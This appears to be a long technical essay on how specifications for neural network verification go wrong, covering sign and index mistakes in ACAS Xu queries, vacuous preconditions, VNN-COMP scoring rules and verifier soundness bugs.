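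Researchers still use both systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) combines compressed versions of them with lookup tables that correct the networks' errors. The paper also describes ACAS Xu itself as selecting the advisory with the highest value. Someone who applied that description to the ACAS Xu benchmark networks would get the direction wrong.

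Suppose an author reuses the output lines of property 3 for a HorizontalCAS network. The networks that Julian and Kochenderfer trained have three inputs instead of five, so the author would have to rewrite the precondition. The output lines would still fit, because both systems have five outputs. But those lines describe clear of conflict having the lowest score, which for HorizontalCAS makes it the *worst* option. A network that always advised clear of conflict when another aircraft was straight ahead would never meet that condition, so the verifier would return unsat and the dangerous network would pass. A sensible network that ranked clear of conflict last would get sat and fail.

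*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) reports similar behavior in the policy behind VerticalCAS, which tends to advise clear of conflict when a near-collision is imminent and unavoidable. To avoid this, the system uses the advisory for six seconds out whenever less time remains.

An author can make the same mistake while working with a single network. Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, and property 3 says that it must not have the lowest. Their output conditions differ only in the direction of four comparison signs, so copying these lines from one property to the other has the same effect as confusing the two scoring conventions.

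### A changed sign that is not a mistake

Two descriptions of property 1 appear to contradict each other. In MathWorks' list, the clear-of-conflict score must always be *above* a fixed threshold. In Alberti and colleagues' formula, it is *below* 1,500.

MathWorks states its requirements for its altered networks, whose scores have the opposite sign, so a score of at most 1,500 becomes a score of at least −1,500. Both conditions are correct for their own networks, and the MathWorks wording is neither an error nor a description of the negated query. However, it applies only to the altered networks. For an original network, "at least −1,500" sets no upper limit, so clear of conflict could have an arbitrarily bad score.

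If the scores are reversed, every later step has to account for it. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* uses the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026. It starts from the settings the verifier's developers chose for ACAS Xu, but has to change one from "max" to "min" because the scores are reversed.

The same example reverses the signs of the scores but still subtracts the output mean of 7.52 from each one. To match the competition's normalization exactly, the code would need to add the mean instead. All five scores are therefore about 0.04 too low in normalized units. This doesn't affect the example's result, because it checks property 6, which only compares scores with each other. Property 1 has a fixed threshold, so reusing the code there with the competition's threshold, sign reversed, would lower the limit from 1,500 to about 1,485 and make the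 property slightly too strict.

### Ties

Strict and non-strict comparisons differ only when two values are equal. Alberti and colleagues write property 1 with "< 1500" in a formula and "≤ 1500" in their code, and these give different results only for a score of exactly 1,500.

For comparisons between outputs, the right choice depends on how the system breaks ties. Software commonly picks the first of several equal scores, and clear of conflict comes first. If clear of conflict tied for the lowest score, the system would therefore choose it, which would violate property 3, where that advisory is forbidden, but satisfy property 6, where it is required. This agrees with the ≤ and < in the table of properties above. Property 5 requires strong right, which comes last in MathWorks' order, so a tie would go to another advisory. Its query should therefore count ties as violations, although the literal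 negation of "strong right has the lowest score" would leave them out.

When scores vary continuously, ties usually occupy only a thin boundary between regions, but a network whose outputs have collapsed to a constant can tie everywhere. If y0 and y1 are always 1, the requirement that y0 exceed y1 fails for every input, yet a query with `(< Y0 Y1)` is unsat. Ties can also occur in models that count votes. Alberti and colleagues describe a ten-class support vector machine whose outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9.

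Rounding limits how much precision the choice can add. VNN-COMP 2026 gave full points to counterexamples whose outputs missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, but did not count them against another tool's proof. For the rescaled ACAS Xu networks, that margin is about 0.04 in the networks' original score units.

### The wrong output

VNN-LIB numbers outputs from 0, whereas the VeriVITAL tutorial numbers the advisories from 1, so clear of conflict is number 1 in the tutorial and `Y0` in a query. If an author writes `Y1` for it in property 3, the verifier searches for an input at which *weak left* has the lowest score. It returns unsat for a network that always advises clear of conflict and for one that always advises a strong turn, so the result doesn't show whether the network avoids clear of conflict, the advisory that the property was meant to forbid.

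The same mistake is easier to catch with strong right, the last output in the list, because its index would point to a sixth output that doesn't exist. VNN-LIB 2.0 rejects an index outside the declared range but can't detect a wrong index within it.

Confusing left and right can make a false alarm look like a real danger. Property 5 requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. If the specification's author lists the two strong turns in the wrong order, a correct network will fail the check. The engineer who inspects the counterexample will probably use the same wrong list and read the network's correct advice as a sharp turn towards the intruder.

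Swapped indices can also select the wrong network. MathWorks's description of the ACAS Xu file names puts the index for time before the index for the previous advisory, but its example and VeriVITAL's files use the opposite order. Property 10 applies to the network for a previous advisory of strong left and 20 seconds remaining, which is file 4_5. Someone who followed the description would choose file 5_4, which is for strong right and 10 seconds. That file exists and has the same input and output variables, so the verifier would run without reporting an error.

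### Which mistakes show

| Mistake | Likely verdict | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement asserted without negation | sat if the network ever meets it; unsat if it never does | Probably after sat, because the counterexample shows good behavior; not after unsat |
| "And" instead of "or" between violations | often unsat, even for a bad network | Unlikely from one result; a batch may have suspiciously many proofs |
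| "Or" instead of "and" within a violation | often sat, even for a good network | Yes, if someone checks which output won |
| Lowest and highest confused, for an advisory the network must not give | unsat if it always gives that advisory; sat if it ever ranks it last | Not after unsat; after sat, only by applying the system's real selection rule |
| Lowest and highest confused, for an advisory the network must give | sat for almost any good network | Probably, by applying the real selection rule |
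| Strict and non-strict comparisons confused | usually unchanged | Rarely, and it seldom matters unless ties are common |
| Wrong output, within range | sat or unsat, about a different output | Not after unsat; after sat, only with the correct output order |
| Output index out of range | none in VNN-LIB 2.0, which rejects the query | Yes |

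## When does a property hold only because no input meets its precondition?

Unlike most of the mistakes described so far, a precondition that contradicts itself leaves the verifier with no inputs to examine. The correct answer is then unsat for every network, including one with random weights.

A property of the form "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If no input makes P true, the property holds whatever the network does, and it is called vacuous. Suppose an author writes a precondition that requires the ownship's normalized speed to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.45. No speed satisfies both limits, so a verifier could prove that the network always advises a strong left turn under this precondition, and could also prove that it never does.

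A proof can also be almost useless when the region contains some inputs, either because the region is only a single point or because the real system never produces any of the inputs in it.

| Region | Typical cause | What an unsat result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | a lower bound above an upper bound, or constraints that contradict each other | nothing about the network |
| One point | a tiny radius, or bounds that round to the same number | what a single run of the network would show |
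| Only inputs that never occur | an encoding or normalization mistake | behavior that nobody will ever see |

### How a white pixel empties a region

Take images with a normalization mean of 0.5 and a scale of 0.25. A white pixel has a raw value of 1, so it becomes (1 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 2. A perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.1255, and the robustness query lets the pixel range from 1.8745 to 2.1255. The author then remembers that pixels lie between 0 and 1 and adds that limit too:

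```
(assert (and (>= X0 1.8745) (<= X0 2.1255)))
(assert (and (>= X0 0.0) (<= X0 1.0)))
```

No number is both at least 1.8745 and at most 1, so the query is unsat whatever the other lines contain. The bounds should have been −2 and 2, the values of black and white after normalization.

With these constants, a pixel's range overlaps the added limit only if the pixel starts between 120 and 199 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A single darker or brighter pixel empties the whole region, and nearly every photograph has one, so the network would appear robust on almost the entire test set. The contradiction is also easy to overlook in the file, because a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and the two conflicting lines may be thousands of lines apart.

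Comparing a network's robustness results with its accuracy can reveal a faulty input region. Each region should contain its own unperturbed image, so when the query uses the true label, a network can't be robust around an image it mislabels. If a classifier with 80% accuracy is "proved" robust on 99% of the images, some of those regions must be missing their own image. If the query instead uses the label the network predicts, 99% is possible without any mistake.

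### Regions that shrink to a point

Rounding can reduce an input range to a single value. Property 3 of ACAS Xu covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, which normalize to −0.30353 and −0.29855. If an author rounds to two decimals, both bounds become −0.30, and the query covers only a distance of 1,713 feet, although the angles and speeds still vary. A network that gave dangerous advice at 1,600 feet could pass.

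If every input's lower and upper bounds are equal, as in an example query from Roy and colleagues, the verifier evaluates the network at only one point. This can be legitimate, for instance to test a tool, but calling the property "proved" suggests far more than the result supports.

Computer arithmetic can remove even that point. Alberti and colleagues note that CAISAR writes its specifications in double precision, while the ACAS Xu networks work only in single precision. The double-precision number closest to 0.1 has no exact single-precision equivalent. If both bounds equal that number, the region mathematically contains one input, but the network cannot receive it.

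### Inputs that the system never produces

Some inputs represent categories. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input with two values, yes and no, which the network receives as 0 and 1. A query could list both values, as x = 0 or x = 1, but each "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification. The usual solution is to write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also admits meaningless values such as 0.005 and 0.97.

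This interval becomes vacuous if the switch is normalized before it reaches the network. Suppose that 30% of the training records have the value 1. The mean is then 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.458, so normalization maps 0 to −0.65 and 1 to 1.53. The constraint 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 excludes both values. The interval still contains infinitely many numbers, so a solver can find one, but they all represent a switch that is neither on nor off.

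When the encoding is right, the interval can instead cause false alarms. It contains both values the input can actually take, so an unsat result is sound, but a sat result may rely on a value in between that never occurs. Take a network with the output y = |2x − 1| and the requirement that y be at least 0.5. The output is 1 for both yes and no, so the network always meets the requirement in practice. The verifier can still return x = 0.5, where y is 0, as a counterexample.

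For a few switches, the author can avoid this by writing one query for each combination of settings, but ten switches already need 1,024 queries. The author can also build the restriction into the network. An artificial benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lets yes/no variables range between 0 and 1, then uses half of the network to force them back to 0 or 1, using two hidden units per variable.

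Meaningless images vastly outnumber real ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) observes that counterexamples to properties about all inputs often look nothing like the data and have little value. In *VeriFlow* (2024), the verifier's counterexamples for a network that reads handwritten digits were noise that the network classified with high confidence. When the researchers used a generative model of the data to restrict the search, the verifier found odd but recognizable digits instead.

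Such a restriction is part of the precondition, however, and it can exclude too many inputs. A generative model that has learned only neat handwriting would exclude the scrawled digits on which the network is most likely to fail. A team that keeps narrowing the precondition until the counterexamples stop may end up with a proof that covers very few inputs.

### What hardware verification found first

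Hardware engineers encountered vacuity decades before anyone verified neural networks. In *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*, Beatty and Bryant (1994) verified a 16-bit microprocessor circuit with little more than a symbolic simulator, which runs a circuit on variables instead of particular values. They called the problem "antecedent failure", meaning that in a rule of the form "if A, then B", A never happens.

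The standard example is a rule that every request is eventually granted. If no component ever sends a request, the design satisfies the rule even if the circuit that issues grants is broken.

In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings. The 20% figure is one group's rule of thumb and doesn't indicate how often neural network queries are vacuous. Later experience was more mixed. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem, and they warn that users may wait a long time for results they don't care about.

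Kupferman and Moshe Vardi generalized the idea beyond implications. *LASA* (2025), which applies it to chip security properties written by language models, says that a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula is true and some part of it has no effect on that result. Checking a part doesn't require trying every possible replacement for it. If the formula has the same truth value with "true" in that place as with "false", the part has no effect.

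To test a network property, a reviewer can replace its postcondition with "true" and then with "false". The property always holds with "true" but holds with "false" only if no input meets the precondition, so the two results agree exactly when no input does. The definition also applies to the precondition, which has no effect if the output threshold is so loose that no input could produce an output above it.

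Vacuity is easier to detect for networks than for hardware in one respect. Whether a request ever occurs may depend on the circuit, but the set of inputs that meet a precondition doesn't depend on the network. If that set is empty, the property holds vacuously for every network, so one check covers all 45 ACAS Xu networks. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls specifications that every system satisfies vacuously "inherently vacuous".

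Confidence-based robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues mention, is one exception. It tolerates unstable answers near the boundary between two classes. If an author writes it as "whenever the network is confident, small changes don't alter its answer", a network that is never confident satisfies it vacuously, because no input meets the precondition. Only a check that includes the network can reveal this.

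Other parts of the hardware work on vacuity don't apply well to neural network specifications. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that could be stricter and still hold. Almost any numerical property fits that description. If a clear-of-conflict score never exceeds 1,400, a limit of 1,500 could be lowered to 1,499 and still hold, but that doesn't make the original limit a mistake.

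### Solving the precondition and asking for a witness

The fastest check uses only the input lines of the query. It compares each input's highest lower bound with its lowest upper bound. If the lower bound is greater than the upper bound for any input, the region is empty. For the white pixel, these bounds are 1.8745 and 1. A short script can check thousands of inputs in well under a second.

Some preconditions relate inputs to each other, for instance by requiring the intruder to be slower than the ownship. Checking these requires a linear programming solver to look for an input that satisfies all the constraints together, because comparing bounds is not enough. If the precondition contains an "or", each alternative needs its own check. Suppose a property is meant to cover an intruder on the left or on the right, but the bounds for the left contradict each other. Inputs on the right can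 still meet the precondition, so a proof would cover only one of the two cases the author intended.

This check is conclusive for empty regions, but a one-point region passes it, and so does the switch that is neither on nor off.

The solver should therefore also return a witness, an input that meets the precondition, so that a reviewer can convert it to real units and check it. For the normalized switch, any number between 0 and 1 converts back to a setting between 0.30 and 0.76, which is plainly wrong. One witness may mislead, because a region can contain a sensible encounter and many absurd ones. Asking for the smallest and largest value of each input is better, which for five inputs means ten witnesses. Even these will look fine if the reviewer converts them with the same wrong constants that the author used.

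### Replacing the postcondition with "false"

The check from hardware verification replaces the postcondition with "false". A query contains the negated postcondition, and the negation of "false" is "true", which adds no constraint. The specification's author can therefore make the replacement by deleting the output lines, then run the verifier again. The verifier should return sat, with any input that meets the precondition as the "counterexample". Unsat means that no input meets the precondition, and a timeout is inconclusive. If the verifier requires an output constraint, the author can supply one that always holds, such as `(>= Y0 Y0)`.

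Replacing the postcondition is mathematically equivalent to checking the input lines, but in practice it also tests the software in between. If the author replaces the postcondition in a high-level language, the compiler generates a new query and the verifier reads it, so the run can expose a contradiction introduced by either the compiler or the verifier.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) applies the same idea to mathematical theorems written for Lean, a proof checker. The paper's program replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the existing proof still works. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction.

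One of their theorems was about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source orders the zeros by absolute value, but the Lean version required their real parts to increase, which is impossible for the full list of zeros. The proof compiled, and every language model judge in the comparison accepted the translation as faithful. Only the vacuity check flagged it. The discovery of this error had led Mei and Douglas to build the check, so the result is weaker evidence for the check than it may seem. It is better evidence that a contradiction can survive careful reading.

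On three other collections of theorems, the vacuity checks raised 39 flags, and expert review found that 21 were false alarms. Much of that testing looked for suspiciously easy proofs, because two of the collections had no finished proofs to run the swap on. There is less doubt with a network query, because a query whose precondition has no solutions needs fixing.

### Counting real inputs inside the region

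A solver can't determine which inputs are realistic because, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, there is usually no mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. A reviewer can instead run recorded inputs through the deployed system's preprocessing code and count how many satisfy the precondition. Using the deployed code matters because preprocessing with constants copied from the specification would reproduce its mistakes.

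The count needs adapting for a robustness property. Two different photographs almost never lie within 8/255 of each other, so the region around an image will contain no other image from the dataset. The reviewer can instead produce realistic variations of the original and count those that fall inside the region.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) did this in *NLP Verification* for two networks that classify sentences. One recognizes medical questions, and the other recognizes people asking whether they are talking to a robot. Software turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a small cube around each list. To see what the cubes contained, the researchers generated variations of the sentences with typing errors, missing words and other changes.

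| Sentences | Cube radius | Cubes verified | Variations inside the cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.005 | 97.86% | 10 of 11,209 |
| Medical | 0.05 | 5.00% | 3,194 of 11,209 |
| Robot identity | 0.005 | 88.67% | 2,821 of 144,500 |
| Robot identity | 0.05 | 0% | 55,592 of 144,500 |

The last column shows that almost none of the altered medical questions fell inside a cube, so the proofs behind the 97.86% guaranteed very little about questions that users might type. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". They got a better balance by building each region around a sentence and its variations instead of using a cube of fixed size.

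The reviewer should also check the labels of the inputs inside each verified region. A language model in the same study reworded a question about whether the user was talking to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which changed its meaning. If the reworded question falls inside a verified region, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

If no recorded inputs meet the precondition, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the precondition is wrong. Some of the most important properties concern near-collisions and other events that are rare in any recording. A high count doesn't prove that the precondition is right either, because the inputs may all fall in one small part of the region it defines.

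### Measuring the region in real units

The remaining check is to convert each pair of bounds to real units and subtract. *SpecRepair* (2021) lists the ACAS Xu properties before normalization, which makes this easy for property 3. With the inputs' physical limits as upper bounds where the property has none, the widths are:

| Input | Covered values | Width |
|---|---|---|
| distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 300 ft |
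| angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | 6.9 degrees |
| intruder's heading | 3.10 to π radians | 2.4 degrees |
| ownship speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 220 ft/s |
| intruder speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 240 ft/s |

The rounding mistake described earlier would show up here as a distance of zero feet. The table also shows a limit of the correct property that its English description leaves out. An exactly opposite heading is π, and all the covered headings lie on one side of it. An intruder whose course is one degree off in the other direction has a heading of about −3.12 radians, which is outside the region, so a proof of property 3 doesn't apply to it.

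The width of each input range is more useful to a reviewer than the volume of the whole region. Property 3's region covers only about one forty-millionth of the ACAS Xu input space, simply because five fairly narrow ranges are multiplied together. Few reviewers could judge a volume of 10⁻⁶⁰, which is the size of Casadio and colleagues' smaller cubes, but a pilot can judge a width of 300 feet.

An input interval's width doesn't show whether the interval is in the right place. In property 1, confusing meters with feet moved the covered distances to between 17,053 and 18,520 feet. That range is 1,467 feet wide but contains none of the intended distances, which start at 55,948 feet. For a yes/no input, an interval from 0 to 1 has the width a reviewer would expect, even if the network never receives a 0 or a 1.

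## What errors have been found in published specifications?

No published work appears to measure how often neural network specifications are wrong. Most of the mistakes described so far are hypothetical but plausible, and a few are real discrepancies. VNN-COMP is an obvious place to look for more. In 2026 it scored verifiers on 3,618 instances from 30 benchmarks, with each instance consisting of a network, a query and a time limit.

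The main text of the competition's reports from 2023 to 2026 mentions no property that anyone corrected or withdrew because it failed to express its author's intention. Public discussion of the benchmarks has been about other issues, such as difficulty. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) describes a thread in which organizers and competitors concluded that no tool from the 2022 competition could handle the traffic-sign benchmark. The lack of reported corrections is not very reassuring, because the competition has almost no way of noticing specification errors.

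### Why the scoring misses them

Ladner and colleagues explain that the organizers generally don't know the right answer to an instance in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it with a valid counterexample. If every tool returns unsat, there is no counterexample to check, and they all get their points.

The table applies these rules to property 1 and a network that satisfies it.

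| Query | Answer from a correct tool | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Property 1 as intended | unsat | 10 |
| Threshold of 1,500 for a network with rescaled scores | unsat | 10 |
| Ownship speed both above 0.5 and below 0.45 | unsat | 10 |
| Requirement written without its negation | sat, with a valid counterexample | 10 |

Tools lose points only for wrong answers to the query as written. In the last row, a tool that answered the intended query instead would report unsat and lose 150 points, because another tool's counterexample would contradict it.

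Even for ACAS Xu, the most thoroughly studied benchmark, two published versions of property 4 give different ranges for the intruder's speed. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the verifier nnenum answered all 186 ACAS Xu instances without a penalty. nnenum would have earned its points for a correct answer whichever range the competition's file contains.

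### What the benchmark descriptions reveal

To find a mismatch, a reviewer needs to know what the author meant. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions for 23 of the 30 benchmarks and say they have not yet obtained the rest. Two of the remaining benchmarks, Collins Aerospace and CCTSDB, already lacked a description in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The proposers may explain their intentions elsewhere, but reviewers cannot check these queries against the competition's own report.

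Where descriptions exist, some contain slips. The LinearizeNN benchmark tests whether the output of an aircraft taxiing controller stays between two bounds. Its description gives the form of the *query* as "lower bound ≤ output ≤ upper bound", but that is the requirement, and the query should describe an output outside the bounds. The wording has stayed the same since 2024. It is probably loose language, as in the VeriVITAL tutorial, and doesn't show that the files are wrong.

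The input size listed for Yolo, an object-detection benchmark, is also wrong. Its network takes an image of 3 × 52 × 52 values, or 8,112 inputs, but the overview table in the same report lists between 1 and 308, the same range as for NN4Sys, an unrelated benchmark about computer systems. Somebody probably copied the range from the wrong row, and the error appears in three consecutive reports. For TinyImageNet, the description gives images of 64 × 64 × 3 values, or 12,288 inputs, while the table lists 9,408, which matches images of 56 × 56 pixels. Cropping would explain the difference, but the description doesn't mention any, and a reviewer would need to know about it to reconstruct a query from its original photograph.

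None of these slips affects a verdict, because verifiers don't read the descriptions. But the slips suggest that the descriptions get little checking, even though reviewers have to rely on them to learn what a query was supposed to mean.

### Requirements hidden in the network file

Some of the benchmarks also put part of the specification outside the query. The ml4acopf benchmark checks whether a network's plan for a power grid respects limits on voltage, power flow and generation. Some of these limits involve sines and cosines, which the original VNN-LIB format can't express. The proposers therefore added a second component to the network that calculates how badly each limit is violated, and the query only compares the result with a threshold.

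LinearizeNN's requirement relates the output to the input, so its proposers used a different workaround: they added connections that copy the inputs into the output, followed by a layer that computes the linear formula. In cersyve, a set of control problems, the ONNX file contains the controller, the equations for the physical system and the safety constraints.

These are reasonable solutions to a limitation of the format. But a wrong sign in the power-flow equations would be a specification error inside the ONNX file, and a reviewer could not find it by reading the VNN-LIB query alone, because the query would look normal.

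### Mismatches that the authors disclose

Some gaps between a query and reality are intentional. The ml4acopf proposers say that their changes to the grid's load do "not exactly match physical laws". They want to know whether the network's answers stay acceptable anyway.

MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves slightly. The proposers calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, and the query lets each pixel vary independently within its range. The query therefore covers every image the moving camera could record, but also many it couldn't, such as one in which neighboring pixels come from different camera positions. An unsat result proves that the classifier keeps its answer throughout the movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces. The movements are also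 tiny. One of the example radii is a hundredth of a millimeter, so describing a verified classifier as "robust to camera motion" would claim far more than was proved.

Other benchmarks have specifications that don't express any intended requirement. TLLVerifyBench, for example, pairs its networks with a random number and a random direction of inequality. The resulting queries are useful for measuring speed, but they can't misstate what someone intended.

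### A result worth a second look

In 2023 the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 42 of the 45 traffic-sign instances, and no tool proved any instance. The benchmark has three networks, three images per network and five perturbation radii, the smallest of which is one step of brightness on a scale of 255. Nine instances use that radius, and only three of the 45 remained unsolved, so at least six of the nine have a counterexample in which no pixel changes by more than one step.

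This may simply be how these networks behave. They are binary networks, which round intermediate values to plus or minus one, so a tiny change can flip a value from one to the other. But a scaling error that made the region too large would produce the same pattern. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but converting a few counterexamples back into pictures probably would. Nothing in the published results indicates that the queries are wrong, but a specification review could investigate them, which the competition does not do.

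### When a tool misreads a correct query

The reports do document a related problem, in which a tool misreads a correct file. In 2023 the verifier NeuralSAT received 35 penalties, which a footnote attributes to incorrect parsing of constraints in the NN4Sys benchmark. But the detailed results list all 35 penalties under traffic signs and none under NN4Sys, so either the footnote or the table names the wrong benchmark.

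Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precisely defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues mention subtle differences in what each one accepted. In 2026, the parser in a new tool called Agate still could not handle strict inequalities. Version 2.0 comes with shared parsers, which should reduce these differences.

A misread query misleads anyone who relies on the result just as a miswritten one does, because in both cases the verifier proves a property that nobody intended. A second tool can expose a misread query, though not a miswritten one.

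The competition can also penalize correct answers. In 2024, NeuralSAT and CORA lost points because their correct results were in the wrong output format. NeuralSAT originally scored zero in the main track, and the organizers later published corrected scores. The penalty counts therefore mix several kinds of failure and do not measure the number of specification errors.

### The 2026 change to counterexample checking

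One rule change concerned the meaning of a written property. Computers round numbers, so a verifier may report a counterexample that slightly violates one of the query's constraints when the organizers check it. Earlier competitions accepted these counterexamples if the violation was within a fixed tolerance.

A tolerance on the input region changes the property being checked. For example, if a network returns its input unchanged and the input must be between 0 and 1, a query for an output above 1 is unsat. If the organizers let the input exceed its limit by 0.0001, a tool can submit 1.0001 and the query becomes sat. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be counted as correct, one for the property as written and the other for a slightly different, unwritten property.

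The effect on the scores was large. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports the results both with no tolerance and with a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

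With the tolerance, the organizers accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more claims of unsat. This most affected SobolBox, which estimates the range of outputs from samples and doesn't guarantee its unsat results. For ACAS Xu, a millionth in normalized distance is less than an inch, which is too small to matter to a pilot but can still determine whether a property is true.

Hardware could also affect whether a counterexample was valid. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the competition's mailing list about inputs that were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another.

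Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organizers run the network with fixed software versions. They still allow the small margin on outputs described earlier. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference run also rounds numbers, and the result in a case very close to the boundary may still depend on how the software calculates it.

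The change makes the competition follow the text of each query more closely, but it doesn't correct errors in that text. If an author sets a distance limit five feet too low, the organizers will now enforce the mistaken limit exactly.

### Verifier bugs are easier to study

Researchers know much more about errors in verifiers than about errors in specifications, partly because they can test verifiers on problems with known answers. A 2023 incident showed the need for such tests. Marabou reported proving all 200 instances of a benchmark on vision transformers, a more complex type of image classifier, while α,β-CROWN proved 79. Nobody submitted a counterexample, so Marabou received full marks.

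After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team found that some of these proofs were unsound. Marabou had passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, which could report that no solution existed where the researchers expected one. Marabou had finished second overall, but would have finished fourth without the 100 points from this benchmark.

The benchmark's design had made the error hard to catch. To keep only difficult instances, its proposers had removed every image that a simple method could verify and every image for which they could find a counterexample. Removing the images with known counterexamples also removed the cases most likely to expose a false proof.

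Filters like these can also hide specification errors when a team runs them on its finished queries. A query that lacks its negation will usually have an easy "counterexample", so the first filter discards it. The second filter discards queries with far too loose a threshold because they are easy to prove. The published benchmark improves, but the error remains in the script that generated the discarded queries unless somebody investigates why they were so easy.

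The α,β-CROWN team later proposed SoundnessBench, whose networks have built-in counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. In the 2025 version every instance was sat, so an unsat answer probably meant a bug. The SAT ReLU benchmark instead translates 100 logic puzzles into networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the right answers are known from the start.

Such tests, together with the comparison between tools, make verifier bugs fairly visible. In the 2026 main track, the organizers counted 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Agate accounted for 955 of them, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processed them. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

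But SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU define the right answer relative to the query, so they can't expose a specification error. A comparable test for specification errors would need to pair stated intentions with queries, some of which contain known mistakes. The four competition reports describe no such benchmark.

### Slips in printed examples

Three papers by specialists also appear to contain errors. The first sample query in Roy and colleagues' paper on VNN-LIB 2.0 appears to restrict its inputs to exactly zero and to lack a bracket. The first query in a paper on the compiler for the Vehicle language appears to have a misplaced bracket. In the paper by Cordeiro and colleagues, a Vehicle example seems to call an undefined function, with the arguments in the wrong order.

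The bracket errors may not be in the typeset pages, because brackets can disappear or move when software extracts text from a PDF. Extraction is much less likely to rename a function or swap its arguments. These examples illustrate syntax, and there is no evidence that anyone ran them and relied on the verdict.

A parser should reject a missing bracket and a compiler should reject an undefined name, so the author would find out about either error within seconds. But a query that fixes its inputs to zero by mistake is still valid, so the author would get an answer and no warning.

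The more worrying published error is the mismatch between formula and prose in Demarchi and colleagues' cruise-control example. Both versions are well formed, so no parser would reject either, and the researchers' expertise didn't prevent the error. A few examples found by chance can't show how common such errors are.

### What happened in conventional verified software

The best-known count of specification bugs comes from outside machine learning. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems spread their work over several computers that may crash or lose messages, and are hard to get right. The researchers reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs.

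| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports no bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified, so the proofs evidently worked. The bugs it reports were in the proofs' assumptions, including the specifications. For example, IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a proof that the system met the specification could not guarantee this.

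Specification bugs made up 3 of the 16, or about 19%. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to neural networks, because it covers only the bugs that one team found in three research systems and doesn't measure what proportion of specifications contain an error. A specification for a distributed system is also much longer than property 1 and describes different things.

Eleven of the other bugs were in the code that connects verified software to the outside world. In a neural network system, the corresponding code converts feet to normalized values, orders the color channels or picks the lowest score. The study gives some reason to expect mistakes there, but nobody has repeated it for neural networks.

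### What to count

Anyone who repeated it would have to decide what counts as one specification. VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,008 specification files, but 1,054 of them belong to safeNLP, the benchmark on medical questions and chatbots. Its proposers generated them all with a single software pipeline, so a scaling mistake there could make 35% of the competition's files wrong but only one in 30 of its benchmarks.

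The researchers would also need a record of what each author meant, preferably made before the author wrote the query. Without one, they could catch contradictions and absurd units but would miss a wrong number that looked plausible. For example, either speed range for property 4 would pass.

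## Which errors do stricter formats and high-level languages prevent?

A parser that rejects a missing bracket stops that mistake from reaching a verifier. Designers of specification formats have tried two ways to prevent other mistakes just as reliably. VNN-LIB 2.0 adds rules to the query format, so that more wrong queries are invalid. Vehicle, CAISAR and DNNV generate the query from a readable specification, which relieves the author of error-prone steps such as converting units and negating the requirement.

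### Types and shapes in VNN-LIB 2.0

A version 2.0 query gives its version number, declares each network and then lists its assertions. For property 1, the declaration and two of the six assertions could look like this:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.6) (<= X[0] 0.6798577687)))
(assert (> Y[0] 3.9911256459))
```

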